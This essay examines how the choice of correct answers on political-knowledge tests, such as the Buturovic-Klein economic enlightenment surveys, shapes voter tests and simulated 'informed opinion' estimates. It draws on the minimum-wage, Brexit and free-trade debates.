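# Contested Facts and the Experts Who Define the Correct Answer

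## What an answer key is and where one is needed

An answer key is the list of answers that a designer treats as correct when testing what people know, or when estimating what they would want if they knew more. Political scientists have used such lists for decades to measure how much citizens know about politics, and some philosophers would give the results a role in elections. Most answers on existing keys are easy to check, such as which party controls the legislature. It is harder to decide the correct answer for contested claims, which are factual claims that informed people, including some with relevant training, still dispute.

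One contested question is whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage* cites a poll from the late 1940s in which 90 percent of economists agreed that raising the minimum wage increased unemployment among minimum-wage workers. Decades later, when a panel of prominent economists answered a differently worded question, only 26 percent expected a $15 minimum to cut low-wage employment substantially. A designer who asks the public this question still has to mark an answer as correct.

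In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, proposed that citizens should have to pass a test before they vote, by analogy with the driving test. It would cover basic facts about the candidates and "generally relevant basic social science", because Brennan wants to screen out citizens who lack the expertise to evaluate the policies on offer. If a candidate is running on a higher minimum wage, its effect on jobs seems highly relevant, and the examiner needs an official answer to any question about it.

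Surveys of public knowledge run into the same problem. Buturovic and Klein (2010), in *Economic Enlightenment in Relation to College-going, Ideology, and Other Variables*, scored 4,835 American adults on eight economic statements. One was "Minimum wage laws raise unemployment". Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, or say they were not sure. The key, which appears in Econ Journal Watch's *New Buturovic-Klein Survey on Economic Enlightenment, Results Coming May 2011*, classifies disagreement as "unenlightened".

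The economist Roderick Hill (2010) objected in *The Unenlightening "Economic Enlightenment in Relation to College-going, Ideology and Other Variables"* that "somewhat disagree" is a defensible answer. He argued that this is partly because the evidence is unclear and partly because many employers have monopsony power, meaning they face so little competition for workers that they can hold wages down. A modest minimum wage need not reduce employment when employers have this power. Buturovic and Klein had defended their key by imagining a minimum wage of $20, at which unemployment "would go up a lot", but they had also told readers to take each statement as a claim about what happens by and large. Hill thought the two instructions contradictory, and that seems right. The federal minimum at the time was $7.25, so the effect of a $20 minimum is weak evidence about typical minimum wage laws. Buturovic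 and Klein did list their choice of enlightened answers among the controversial features of the study.

A simulation of informed opinion also needs an answer key, though less visibly. It estimates what the public would want if everyone got every test question right. If the test includes the minimum-wage item, the designer's choice of correct answer determines whether the simulated public agrees that minimum wages cost jobs or denies it. Support for a higher minimum wage would presumably differ between the two.

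### Epistocracy and the simulated oracle

Epistocracy is a political system that gives more power to people it considers more knowledgeable. Brennan's case for it starts from the point that one vote almost never decides an election, so learning economics to vote well isn't worth the effort, and most people sensibly don't bother. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), Brennan listed several possible forms: extra votes for citizens who pass a test, a vote only for those who pass, an "enfranchisement lottery" that lets 10,000 randomly chosen citizens vote after a competence-building exercise, and government by "simulated oracle". Brennan's book *Against Democracy*, from the same year, also discusses a veto for a council of knowledgeable citizens and a scheme in which citizens vote only on values.

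The simulated oracle is the form that leans most heavily on statistics. It would work roughly like this:

1. Every citizen reports which candidates and policies they support.
2. They also disclose demographic information, such as age, income and race.
3. They take a test of basic political knowledge.
4. A statistician fits a model of how support for each policy varies with test scores and demographics.
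5. For each citizen, the statistician raises the test score to the maximum, leaves everything else as it was, and notes the new probability that this citizen would support the policy.
6. The average of those probabilities is the public's "enlightened preference", and the government acts on it in place of the preference that people reported.

Brennan leaves the calculation to "any statistician". The fourth and fifth steps follow a method that the political scientist Scott Althaus developed. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) describes it in detail. If well-informed poor people want different things from well-informed rich people, the model can keep that difference rather than simply giving everyone the opinions of the best-informed citizens. This matters because high scorers are disproportionately white, older and well-off, and an ordinary voting test would shift power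 towards them. Brennan thinks the simulated oracle avoids this.

Ahlstrom-Vij, a philosopher who defends a version of the idea, rejects the label "epistocracy" for it. Everyone keeps the vote and the model filters the whole electorate's input, so on this view the result is still a democracy, a "modelled" one. López-Guerra points out in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* that the simulated oracle rests on a competency test, just as a restricted franchise does. Whichever label one prefers, the test is still needed, and someone has to supply its correct answers.

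### Scoring people and idealizing them

An answer key therefore has two uses, scoring and idealizing. To score, the designer compares a person's answers with the key and reports the share that match as the person's knowledge score. To idealize, the designer uses the scores to calculate what a person or a public would prefer if it knew what the key treats as the facts. The result is an informed-opinion estimate. Researchers call the gap between that estimate and the preferences people report an information effect.

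A mistake in the answer key does different damage in a voting test than in a simulation. A labour economist who has studied minimum wages for years and concluded that moderate ones eliminate almost no jobs would lose a point under Buturovic and Klein's key. In a voting test, losing enough points would mean losing the vote. In a simulation, the economist keeps the vote, but the statistician replaces the economist's stated preference with an estimate of what a demographically similar person would want after getting that item "right". The error is harder to see in a simulation because it is spread across the estimates for the whole population.

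"Fully informed" is a technical term that can mislead. As Ahlstrom-Vij (2024) explains in *Political Knowledge*, it usually means a perfect score on a civics-style test, not omniscience or even expertise. In one British dataset that Ahlstrom-Vij analyses, the maximum score required correct answers to four true-or-false statements, which someone guessing on all four would achieve about one time in sixteen. Defenders of such short tests say they distinguish people who follow politics from those who don't about as well as long tests do. That may well be true, but a perfect score on one is still a modest standard for calling someone "fully" informed.

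### How the estimates developed

Three works from 1996 to 2003 shaped this literature. Larry Bartels's "Uninformed Votes" (1996) compared better- and worse-informed voters with similar characteristics to estimate how the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 would have gone if every voter had been fully informed. Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate* that the actual popular vote differed from this hypothetical result by three percentage points on average. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats did almost two points better, but the same candidate would have won each election. Individual votes fell about halfway between the fully informed choice and a coin flip.

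Bartels used survey interviewers' ratings, on a five-point scale, of how well informed each respondent was. The interviewers had no written answer key, so they relied on their own judgement of what counted as well informed. Later researchers mostly used tests, which at least have a written key that critics can inspect.

Much of the groundwork for those tests came from Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, whose book *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters* also appeared in 1996. They collected more than 2,000 factual questions from about 50 years of surveys. *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) reports that only four in ten of these questions drew correct answers from more than half the respondents. The book also compared people within the same social groups. Better-informed women supported programmes protecting women's rights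 more than less-informed women did, and better-informed people on low incomes gave more support to government help with jobs and living standards. Delli Carpini takes these differences as a sign that knowledge helps people connect politics to their own circumstances.

Althaus's 2003 book extended the simulations from votes to opinions on policy. Across all the survey questions Althaus examined, simulated opinion differed from reported opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the public as a whole and 12.8 points for individuals, whose shifts partly cancelled out. The difference was often large enough to change which side appeared to have a majority or plurality. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that the simulated public was less conservative than the real one on social, environmental and equal-rights questions, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. In later simulations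 of elections elsewhere, researchers found that the outcome would probably have changed in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

These findings count against the view that voters make up for ignorance with shortcuts such as party labels, because if the shortcuts worked, knowing more should change little. But the simulations only compare people who already differ in knowledge, and those people may also differ in ways that the demographic variables miss. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls instead try to inform a representative sample directly, over a few days. Althaus replied that being informed also involves habits of thought and background knowledge that take much longer to acquire. Deliberative polls also require a decision about disputed facts, since somebody has to choose the information that participants receive.

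### Three kinds of question

How hard it is to write a key depends on what goes on it.

Basic political facts are easily checked facts about institutions, office-holders, laws, budgets and party positions, such as which party controls the Senate or whether the federal budget is in deficit. Many people get them wrong, sometimes for partisan reasons. In a 1988 survey that Bartels describes, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 percent to 4.1 percent. Such mistakes do not make the inflation rate a contested claim, because anyone can look it up.

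Social-scientific claims are generalisations about causes and effects in society. Examples from Buturovic and Klein's test are that minimum wages raise unemployment and that rent control leads to housing shortages. No single figure settles such claims, because the answer can depend on the size of the policy, the state of the market and the economic model used. Experts agree far more on some of these claims than on others.

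Some forecasts have no outcome yet, such as those about whether advanced AI will cause a global catastrophe this century or whether a particular government will default on its debt by 2050. Experts may have good reasons for their estimates, but there is no result to check anyone's answer against, including their own.

An obvious way to avoid this problem is to test only basic political facts, as most existing tests do. The political scientist Arthur Lupia complains that such items reflect what academics, journalists and political insiders care about, and asks how knowing the Chief Justice's name helps an ordinary citizen. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that an item only needs to be diagnostic, as a symptom is of a disease. People who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, so a few easy questions can indicate how much someone knows overall.

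This is a reasonable defence of the tests as measures of who follows politics. It is less useful if the aim, as for Brennan, is for voters to be able to judge economic policy, because a person can know who the Speaker of the House is without knowing how labour markets work. It also doesn't keep contested claims out of a simulation entirely. If high scorers on a civics test also tend to share some view about the minimum wage, the model's estimate will probably reflect the policy preferences that go with that view, whether or not the view is correct.

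López-Guerra would move contested claims from the test to the briefing. Voters chosen by the enfranchisement lottery would not need to understand economics themselves, just as a parent can decide on a child's brain surgery after consulting several neurologists without being one. Fifty randomly selected tenured economics professors might score each candidate's economic proposals, and voters would be told the scores, which would serve as the answer key.

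### Who writes the key

In the Los Angeles Times article, Brennan recognizes that parties might rig a political exam for their own benefit, and he offers two remedies. One is to borrow a widely accepted test, such as the American citizenship exam. That would make rigging harder, but a civics exam leaves out most of the social science that Brennan's 2011 proposal was meant to cover. The other is to let citizens choose the exam democratically, because they may know what a good voter should know even if they don't know it themselves. Even if he is right, citizens who agree that voters should understand the minimum wage may still disagree about how it affects employment, and the exam's designer would most likely turn to experts for that answer.

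The most serious objection critics can raise here is that choosing the experts already settles the value-laden questions the procedure was meant to leave to the public. If they are right, an estimate of what informed citizens want partly reflects what its designers, or the experts they picked, already believed.

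## How the answer key changes who looks informed

### Where the key enters the calculation

The knowledge score has a simple formula. Suppose a test has n questions. For person i and question j, let mᵢⱼ equal 1 if the person gives the answer that the designer treats as correct, and 0 otherwise. The person's score is

kᵢ = (mᵢ₁ + mᵢ₂ + … + mᵢₙ) / n

so someone who matches the key on seven questions out of ten scores 0.7.

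To relate support for a policy to scores and demographics, the statistician fits a regression, a formula that links one quantity to several others. If pᵢ is the probability that person i supports the policy, and xᵢ stands for that person's age, income, education and so on, the usual form is

log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) = α + β·kᵢ + γ·xᵢ

The logarithm keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The statistician picks the values of α, β and γ that best fit the survey. If β is positive, high scorers support the policy more than low scorers with the same demographics do.

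To idealize the public, the statistician keeps α, β, γ and everyone's demographics as they are and replaces every score with 1, the maximum. Each person's new probability of support is then

p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β + γ·xᵢ)))

The average of these probabilities is the informed-opinion estimate.

The answer key enters only through mᵢⱼ. The later formulas contain only the scores, so it is easy to forget that somebody had to choose the correct answers. If the designer reverses the key on a single yes-or-no question, the score of everyone who answered it rises or falls by 1/n, and the statistician gets a new β from the new scores. Everyone who had a perfect score loses it. The new perfect scorers are the people who, under the old key, answered that question wrong and every other question right.

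The designer also chooses which questions go on the test, which can change the scores as much as changing the answer key.

### An informed vote on Brexit

Ahlstrom-Vij illustrates the method with Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The data come from a 2017 British Election Study survey of 2,194 people, interviewed face to face. The survey included six knowledge questions, along with questions about demographics and how each person had voted. Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two of the six because they were so easy that they didn't separate informed respondents from uninformed ones. Each person's score was an estimate of "ability" rather than the share of correct answers, but in both methods the answer key determines which answers count as correct.

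After excluding people with missing answers, Ahlstrom-Vij had 1,467 respondents, of whom 49.4 percent had voted Remain. The regression controlled for a dozen characteristics, including income, religion, education, region, party identity and union membership. Setting every respondent's knowledge score to the maximum raised estimated support for Remain to 54.5 percent, an information effect of 5.1 percentage points. If those respondents had been the whole electorate, that increase would have turned a narrow loss for Remain into a win.

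Two alternative models used different controls. The estimate for Remain was 55.7 percent without party identity and union membership, and 51.9 percent with both and a measure of authoritarian attitudes. The information effect therefore ranged from 2.5 to 6.3 points, always towards Remain. Another version allowed for people who would not vote and put Remain at 55 percent. Ahlstrom-Vij later repeated the exercise with a different British survey, from March 2019, and fewer controls, and found an effect of 4.3 points.

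The direction of the effect looks fairly robust, but its size depends a good deal on the controls. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models when people disagree about which controls to use. Averaging doesn't address disagreement over the correct answers, which stayed the same in all three models. Using one answer key was probably fine here, since the questions were about basic political facts.

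If the survey had also asked whether leaving the EU would make Britain poorer, Remain voters would presumably have said yes more often than Leave voters. Marking "yes" as correct would have raised their scores relative to Leave voters' and made the informed public look more supportive of Remain. Marking "no" as correct would have done the opposite. Some of that shift would be legitimate if the designer had picked the true answer, because a belief about the cost of leaving is a sensible reason to vote one way or the other. But the regression would still produce an estimate if the designer had picked the false one.

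### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the answer key can change who looks informed. In it, 100 people are considering a rise in the minimum wage, and the contested question is whether the rise would cost many jobs.

- 80 of them know all the basic political facts. Of these, 40 answer "no" to the contested question, and 80 percent of that group support the rise. The other 40 answer "yes", and 20 percent of them support it.
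- The remaining 20 people get the basic facts wrong. Half of them support the rise.

Actual support is 32 + 8 + 10 = 50 people, or 50 percent. The simplest informed-opinion estimate is the level of support among people with perfect scores, so it can change with the answer key even when nobody's opinions do. If the designer marks "no" as correct, the perfect scorers are the 40 people who answered "no", and their support is 80 percent. If the designer marks "yes" as correct, support is 20 percent. If the designer drops the question, all 80 people who know the basic facts have perfect scores, and their support is 50 percent.

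A regression uses everyone's scores, so one disputed question on a long test distorts the result less. Suppose the 20 uninformed people get every basic question wrong and split evenly between the "no" and "yes" camps, with the same levels of support as the rest of their camp (8 out of 10 and 2 out of 10). The table also includes a test on which half the questions are contested and each camp gives its own answer to all of them. The regressions have no demographic controls.

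| Contested questions | Support among perfect scorers | Regression, 1 contested question in 10 | Regression, 5 contested questions in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" camp's answers marked correct | 80% | 53% | 77% |
| "Yes" camp's answers marked correct | 20% | 47% | 23% |
| Left out | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When one of the ten questions is contested, the choice of correct answer changes the regression estimate by about 5 points. That is similar to the whole information effect in the Brexit illustration, though the 5-point figure comes from invented numbers. When five questions are contested, the choice changes the estimate by more than 50 points.

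Controls can remove the swing. Suppose everyone in the "no" camp belongs to one party and everyone in the "yes" camp to another, and the statistician adds party to the regression. Within each party, support is the same at every score, so β is zero. Setting the scores to the maximum then leaves the estimate at 50 percent, whichever answer the designer marks as correct.

Controlling for party would also remove any real effect of the belief. Perhaps members of the second party oppose the rise because they think it would reduce employment, and would support it as much as everyone else does if they stopped thinking so. In that case, if "no" is the correct answer, informed support would be 80 percent, and the controlled regression would not detect this. Alternatively, party loyalty might drive both the belief and the opposition, in which case correcting the belief would change nobody's mind about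 the policy and informed support would be 50 percent. The survey responses would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which is true.

Real data are less extreme, because some people disagree with their party. But Ahlstrom-Vij faces much the same choice, and thinks a model should normally leave out authoritarian attitudes. Becoming informed early in life may affect whether a person develops them, and controlling for them would hide that effect. One could make a similar argument about party identity, since people choose parties partly because of what they believe about the economy. Ahlstrom-Vij still includes it in the main Brexit model so that the simulated person keeps the real person's basic political commitments. That is a fair reason, but it requires a view about which parts of someone's politics are commitments and which are mistakes.

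### The economic enlightenment surveys

Buturovic and Klein surveyed economic beliefs using statements that were almost all disputed or ambiguous. They compared how many errors different groups made, without simulating anyone's informed preferences, and had to withdraw their best-known result after changing the selection of questions.

The first survey took place in December 2008. As Econ Journal Watch lists its eight statements, respondents made an error if they disagreed that:

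- restrictions on housing development make housing less affordable
- mandatory licensing of professional services raises their prices
- the standard of living is higher than it was 30 years ago
- rent control leads to housing shortages
- minimum wage laws raise unemployment

They also made an error if they agreed that:

- a company with the largest market share is a monopoly
- third-world workers working for American companies overseas are being exploited
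- free trade leads to unemployment

"Somewhat" and "strongly" counted the same, and "not sure" did not count as an error. The Washington Examiner reproduced the average number of errors from Klein's Wall Street Journal op-ed about the results. The group sizes below come from a table in the paper, as copied by a reader in a comment under RealClearMarkets' *Are You Smarter Than Daniel Klein?* (2010).

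| Self-described ideology | Respondents | Average errors out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 540 | 1.30 |
| Libertarian | 369 | 1.38 |
| Conservative | 1,423 | 1.67 |
| Moderate | 1,086 | 3.67 |
| Liberal | 742 | 4.69 |
| Progressive or very liberal | 577 | 5.26 |

Progressives made about four times as many errors as people who called themselves very conservative. In the op-ed, Klein presented this as strong evidence that the left did not understand economics. Buturovic and Klein had been more careful in the paper's abstract, which acknowledged that some questions challenged left-wing attitudes and none specifically challenged conservative or libertarian ones.

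The paper quickly drew criticism. In the RealClearMarkets article, the statistician Nate Silver objected to the sample, an unweighted internet panel in which only 39 percent of respondents were women and John McCain led Barack Obama by six points. Silver also complained that Buturovic and Klein had asked 16 economic questions but scored only eight. The paper's explanation, quoted in the same reader's comment, was that the other eight were too vague or too narrowly factual, or that the enlightened answer was "too uncertain or arguable". Critics thought some of the scored questions were arguable too. Silver said academic economists were about evenly split on the minimum wage, and suggested taking questions from a high-school economics exam or from surveys of economists. The economist Bryan Caplan had already used economists' own opinions as the standard for judging the public's.

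The New Republic's *Study Proves Libertarian Economists Ignorant* argued that the survey's questions measured agreement with the neoclassical economic model more than they measured knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ideology and Economic Ignorance* (2010) called the findings "very valuable" but pointed out that the survey had skipped subjects on which conservatives were likely to do badly, such as immigration and the drug war.

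Buturovic and Klein (2010) responded well to criticism. They invited eleven critics to write for Econ Journal Watch, which Klein edits, and asked for suggested questions that would challenge conservatives and libertarians. Ruccio, Kain, Hill and Daniel Kuehn accepted. Ruccio and Kain made their verdicts plain in their titles, *A Rigged Test* and *Economic Enlightenment Poll Creates More Heat Than Light*.

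Hill thought the free-trade answer was no better than the minimum-wage answer. Free trade does cause unemployment in industries that lose out to imports, and Hill said that anyone who knows this, including supporters of free trade, should strongly agree that free trade leads to unemployment. Buturovic and Klein had meant something different, that free trade does not raise unemployment overall, but Hill cited a simulation of tariff cuts that found a net increase. Hill also said that whether overseas workers are "exploited" depends on an ethical judgement, so the answer doesn't show what anyone knows about economics.

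Hill also described how people who know no economics could produce the same results. A libertarian who dislikes rent control and assumes that bad policies have bad effects will agree that rent control causes housing shortages and be marked correct. An equally ignorant progressive who likes rent control will disagree and be marked wrong. By Hill's count, this kind of guessing would give conservatives and libertarians the advantage on seven of the eight statements.

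Kuehn (2010) made this a more general objection in *Identification Problems in Economic Enlightenment Surveys*. Whether someone gives the "enlightened" answer depends on what they know, how inclined they are to answer a factual question according to their values, and whether those values happen to match the answer marked correct. Kuehn called this "one equation in three unknowns". A low score might come from ignorance or from a knowledgeable person using the question to express a political view. An ignorant person might also score high because their politics fit the key.

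Kuehn noticed that the groups differed most on questions where their values differed most. The figures in Klein's op-ed fit this reasonably well. On housing restrictions, 67.6 percent of progressives and 22.3 percent of conservatives gave the wrong answer. On the definition of a monopoly, which is less political, 31 percent of progressives and 13 percent of conservatives did. There is still a gap on this second question, which has a fairly clear answer, so these criticisms don't rule out a real difference in knowledge on some points, but they do show that the total scores can't be used to measure its size.

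The second survey went out in December 2010, with the original eight statements and nine new ones. Respondents made an error on the new ones if they agreed that immigrants make American citizens worse off, that war improves a country's economic well-being, or that legalizing drugs would give gangs more wealth and power. They also made an error if they denied that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, or that banning abortion would increase black-market abortions. They were supposed to reject two statements about voluntary transactions: that both parties "necessarily" come away better off, and that everyone else is necessarily unaffected. The last two statements were that drug prohibition fails to reduce people's access to drugs and that gun-control laws fail to reduce their access to guns.

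The new questions reversed the earlier pattern. In an account quoted in the LessWrong post *[link] I Was Wrong, and So Are You*, Klein reports that more than 30 percent of libertarians and more than 40 percent of conservatives denied that a dollar means more to a poor person, compared with 4 percent of progressives. Seventy-eight percent of libertarians said gun-control laws fail to reduce access to guns. Across all 17 questions, no group clearly did better than the others. Buturovic and Klein said in *Economic Enlightenment Revisited* that the new results "vitiated" their evidence that the left was worse, since each group did relatively badly on the questions that challenged its own positions. Their finding that college education made little difference to scores still held.

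Klein (2011) retracted the op-ed's conclusions in *I Was Wrong, and So Are You*, an article for The Atlantic. Klein, a libertarian, blamed "myside bias", the tendency to judge a statement by how well it suits one's existing position, and admitted to the same bias in finding the first results so easy to believe. According to CJR's *A Columnist Recants, but the WSJ Edit Page Won’t Hear it* (2011), Klein had approached the Wall Street Journal about a follow-up and the paper declined.

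The retraction was right, and few researchers would have made it so publicly. But Buturovic and Klein reached it by adding questions, without changing the marked answer to any of the original eight, so the answers that Hill disputed stayed in the key. The ranking depended on the choice of questions. The first eight statements made the left look ignorant, the nine new ones made the right look ignorant, and the full set made everyone look about equally bad. This doesn't show that all groups know about the same amount of economics, because a designer who adds enough questions that annoy conservatives can bring the scores level whatever people know. Kuehn had warned before the second survey that such questions would not by themselves fix the problem.

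The new answers were open to dispute too. Markley (2011), in *Thoughts on Daniel Klein's studies of economic literacy*, argued that most people would take "access" to mean being able to get something at all. Drugs and guns are still fairly easy to get where the law forbids them, so in that sense the laws do fail to reduce access. Buturovic and Klein counted higher prices as reduced access. Markley also objected to the statement that both parties to a voluntary transaction necessarily gain. Someone who thinks nearly all trades benefit both sides might agree and get it wrong, while someone who thinks trade is usually a swindle will disagree and get it right. Markley suspected that Klein's original conclusion had been correct.

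In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter defended the people who denied that a dollar means more to the poor. Economics textbooks commonly teach that one cannot compare the strength of different people's preferences, so a student who learned this might well give the answer that Buturovic and Klein counted as wrong.

When Econ Journal Watch announced the second survey, it listed disagreement as the unenlightened answer to the statements on drug prohibition and gun control, but the published results counted agreement as unenlightened. The announcement was probably a mistake, because it also described all nine new questions as challenging conservative or libertarian views. Still, under the announced key, the 78 percent of libertarians who agreed with the gun control statement would have been right.

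If a statistician had used the 2008 test to estimate informed opinion without controlling for ideology, the highest scorers would have been mostly conservatives and libertarians. The estimated "informed" public would presumably have wanted less regulation than the actual public. A test using only the nine new questions would probably have moved the estimate to the left.

### Does it matter which questions are on the test?

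Ahlstrom-Vij's reply to Lupia's charge of elitism might seem to answer all this. Lupia, whom Ahlstrom-Vij quotes at length, starts from the idea that voters are competent if they reach the conclusion they would have reached with the best available information, and they can do so in many ways. Failing a test on a list of facts shows that a voter is incompetent only if choosing well requires those particular facts. If different or fewer facts would do, the result may reveal little about the voter's competence.

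Ahlstrom-Vij replies that Lupia has confused testing with teaching. A course for voters would need to cover the facts they require, but a test only needs questions that help distinguish informed people from uninformed ones. A British voter can choose sensibly without knowing that the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation, and knowing it isn't enough to make anyone a competent voter. But people who follow politics usually know it, so a question about it can help identify them.

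Ahlstrom-Vij notes that even short political knowledge scales correlate with interviewers' independent ratings of how informed people are, and with how much they participate in politics. Scales with different mixes of questions about institutions, leaders and parties show similar correlations, so changing the mix is unlikely to change people's scores dramatically.

The defence is weaker where it relies on richer and more educated people scoring higher. Ahlstrom-Vij regards political knowledge as a resource and takes this pattern as a good sign, since privileged people usually have more of any resource. But they would also score higher if Lupia were right and the tests reflected elite concerns. The correlations with interviewer ratings and participation are more persuasive, and are probably enough to defend the tests for basic political facts.

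The reply is harder to extend to contested claims. Following the news makes people more likely to know which party controls the legislature, whatever their politics. It doesn't similarly make them more likely to give a particular answer to a question on which well-informed people disagree. In the invented example, half of the informed people and half of the uninformed answer "no" to the contested question, so the answer shows which camp someone belongs to but not how much they know.

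A careful statistician might catch that case. Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two Brexit questions because they didn't separate informed people from uninformed ones well enough, and the same check would remove the contested question in the example, which doesn't separate them at all. But the check would remove only some contested questions. If well-informed people lean one way on a question because of their income or party, it will pass the check, and the answer they prefer will look like the knowledgeable one.

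Researchers usually check that the answers to a test's questions correlate, as a sign that the questions all measure a single trait. This safeguard gets worse as the number of contested questions rises. The answers of Hill's ignorant partisans would pass the check easily, because someone who likes one left-wing policy and thinks it has good effects will tend to view the next one the same way. The single trait being measured could then be ideology.

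Scores also vary with the set of contested questions. Buturovic and Klein's original eight questions favoured conservatives and libertarians, while their nine new ones favoured the left. They chose the new questions to challenge conservatives and libertarians, not at random from all possible economics questions, but a designer with a political aim wouldn't choose at random either.

A question can distinguish people who have read more about a subject from those who have read less, even if the answer marked correct is false. In the late 1940s, when the great majority of economists thought minimum wages reduced employment, an American who had read some economics would probably have agreed, so agreement would have been a good sign of having read economics whether or not the economists were right. Such a question may be good enough for ranking people by how much they have read, but not for an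 informed-opinion estimate, which is supposed to show what people would want if they knew the facts.

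## Which disputed claims can have a correct answer

In *Against Democracy*, Brennan suggests keeping politics out of a voter test by limiting it to "basic facts and fundamental, largely uncontested social-scientific claims". Basic political facts easily meet this standard, but it is much less clear which social-scientific claims do, as his own examples show.

Brennan writes that economists agree "we should have free trade and avoid price controls". "We should have free trade" can't go on a test as it stands, because a recommendation isn't true or false until somebody says what free trade is meant to achieve. He adds that no economically literate person now advocates price controls. But the philosopher Julian Reiss points out in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts* (2019) that a minimum wage is a control on the price of labour, and plenty of economists support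 one.

Reiss uses Brennan's book to argue more broadly that there is no uncontroversial social-scientific knowledge. Part of his argument is that economists judge one another's expertise from within schools of thought. The rest is about the claims themselves and would apply even if everyone agreed on who the experts were.

### Values inside factual questions

Some questions look factual but contain a value judgement. Reiss illustrates this with David Ricardo's 1817 model of trade between England and Portugal, which both make cloth and wine. England has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it gives up less wine to make cloth than Portugal does, and Portugal has one in wine. Once they trade, each specialises in the good where it has the advantage. Total output rises, but English winemakers and Portuguese sheep farmers lose their livelihoods. Anyone who concludes that trade is good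 for England has to assume that more output is good and that it outweighs the winemakers' losses.

Economists often reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Ossa and Redding (2026) broadly favour trade in *The Economics of Tariffs*, but acknowledge that this compensation typically doesn't happen. Reiss adds that money can hardly make up for losing an occupation.

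A designer can catch the obvious cases by looking for evaluative words, such as "good for the country" or "exploited", which Hill objected to in Buturovic and Klein's survey. "Free trade raises GDP" contains no such word, but Reiss calls it "similarly value laden", partly because somebody had to decide what GDP should measure. GDP leaves out unpaid housework, for example, and counts an extra dollar the same whether a rich person or a poor one receives it. Reiss also sees values in economists' models of rational choice and in decisions about how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis.

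This part of the argument seems overstated. Two people can disagree about whether GDP is a good measure of national success and still agree that it rose by 2 percent last year. Choosing the measure took a value judgement, but a respondent can answer the question without sharing it. Reiss concedes much of this, saying that once the value judgements are agreed and the question is fully specified, "there may well be a fact of the matter". Values still affect which questions a designer asks. A test with five questions about GDP and none about the wages of displaced workers favours people who pay attention to GDP.

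### Narrowing "free trade raises GDP"

Reiss's point about context is harder to answer. Generalisations in social science rarely hold everywhere, and whether one is true depends on at least four things:

- the time and place
- whether the question is about the short run or the long run
- the alternative that the policy is compared with
- the measure, or indicator, of success

Reiss calls an answer a "feeble fact" if it is true for a fully specified question and an agreed set of value judgements. It is feeble because it might no longer hold if any part of the question or the values changed. In later work he calls such facts "fragile". A "robust fact" still holds under some such changes. For "free trade raises GDP" to be true without qualifications, it would have to be a very robust fact.

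The table below narrows the claim one step at a time, using the American tariff increases of 2025 as the case.

| What the designer has specified | The claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Free trade raises GDP. |
| Time and place | In the United States in the mid-2020s, freer trade raises GDP. |
| Also the time frame | In the United States in the mid-2020s, freer trade raises GDP in the short run. |
| Also the alternative | Without the tariff increases of 2025, American GDP would have been higher in the short run. |
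| Also a different indicator | Without those increases, Americans would have been better off overall in the short run, counting consumers' losses, producers' gains and tariff revenue. |

Each step rules out a way for informed people to talk past each other.

Place matters because countries at different stages of development may need different policies. Reiss cites the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who argues that nearly all of today's rich countries grew rich with the help of protection and subsidies. He also cites Joan Robinson, who wrote that free trade destroyed a promising Portuguese textile industry while it helped England industrialise. Both examples support the infant-industry argument, which holds that new industries in poorer countries may need protection until they can compete. But *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth?* (Irwin, 2025) reviews 25 years of research and finds that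 reforms reducing import barriers raised growth on average, though the effect varied between countries. A designer could reasonably mark that average as correct, but it would be less help to a voter deciding about a particular country. That voter would also need to know, in Reiss's example, whether present-day Turkey is more like nineteenth-century England or nineteenth-century Portugal.

The correct answer can also depend on the period a claim covers. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tariffs* (den Besten, 2026) reports that tariff increases reduced output and trade over 180 years of American trade policy. Recent increases did more damage than comparable earlier ones, and since the Second World War other countries have responded with larger tariff increases of their own.

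The time frame matters because costs and benefits arrive at different times. A factory facing new foreign competition can close within months, while its workers and capital may take years to move elsewhere. In the infant-industry argument, by contrast, protection costs money at first and pays off only if the industry eventually becomes competitive. Careful survey writers specify the time frame. *Understanding of Trade* (Stantcheva, 2023) cites a poll in which no economist disagreed that freer trade makes production more efficient and gives consumers better choices, and that "in the long run" these gains are much larger than any effects on employment. The statement is also about "freer" trade, so an economist who favours a few tariffs can agree with it.

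Van Bouwel, in *Strengthening the epistemic case against epistocracy and for democracy*, explains the choice of alternative with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. The questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he chose banks over grocery stores. Similarly, free trade might do better than banning imports but worse than a few well-chosen tariffs. In the standard theory that Ossa and Redding set out, any tariff hurts a country that is too small to affect world prices. A large country can gain from a tariff by pushing down the prices that foreign sellers charge, as long as other countries don't retaliate. The correct answer to "does free trade beat a small tariff?" could therefore differ between Iceland and the United States.

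The choice of indicator matters because a policy can raise total output while lowering the income of many workers. Tariffs, for example, can raise prices for consumers while bringing in money for the government.

The claim in the table's last row specifies all four things but still has no known answer, so a designer who did everything Reiss asks would not know what to mark as correct. In *Tariffs in 2025*, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) estimated that consumers' losses from the tariffs were sizable but that gains in income and government revenue roughly offset them. The small net effect could be positive or negative, depending on whether American import prices fell relative to export prices, and the data on that are inconclusive.

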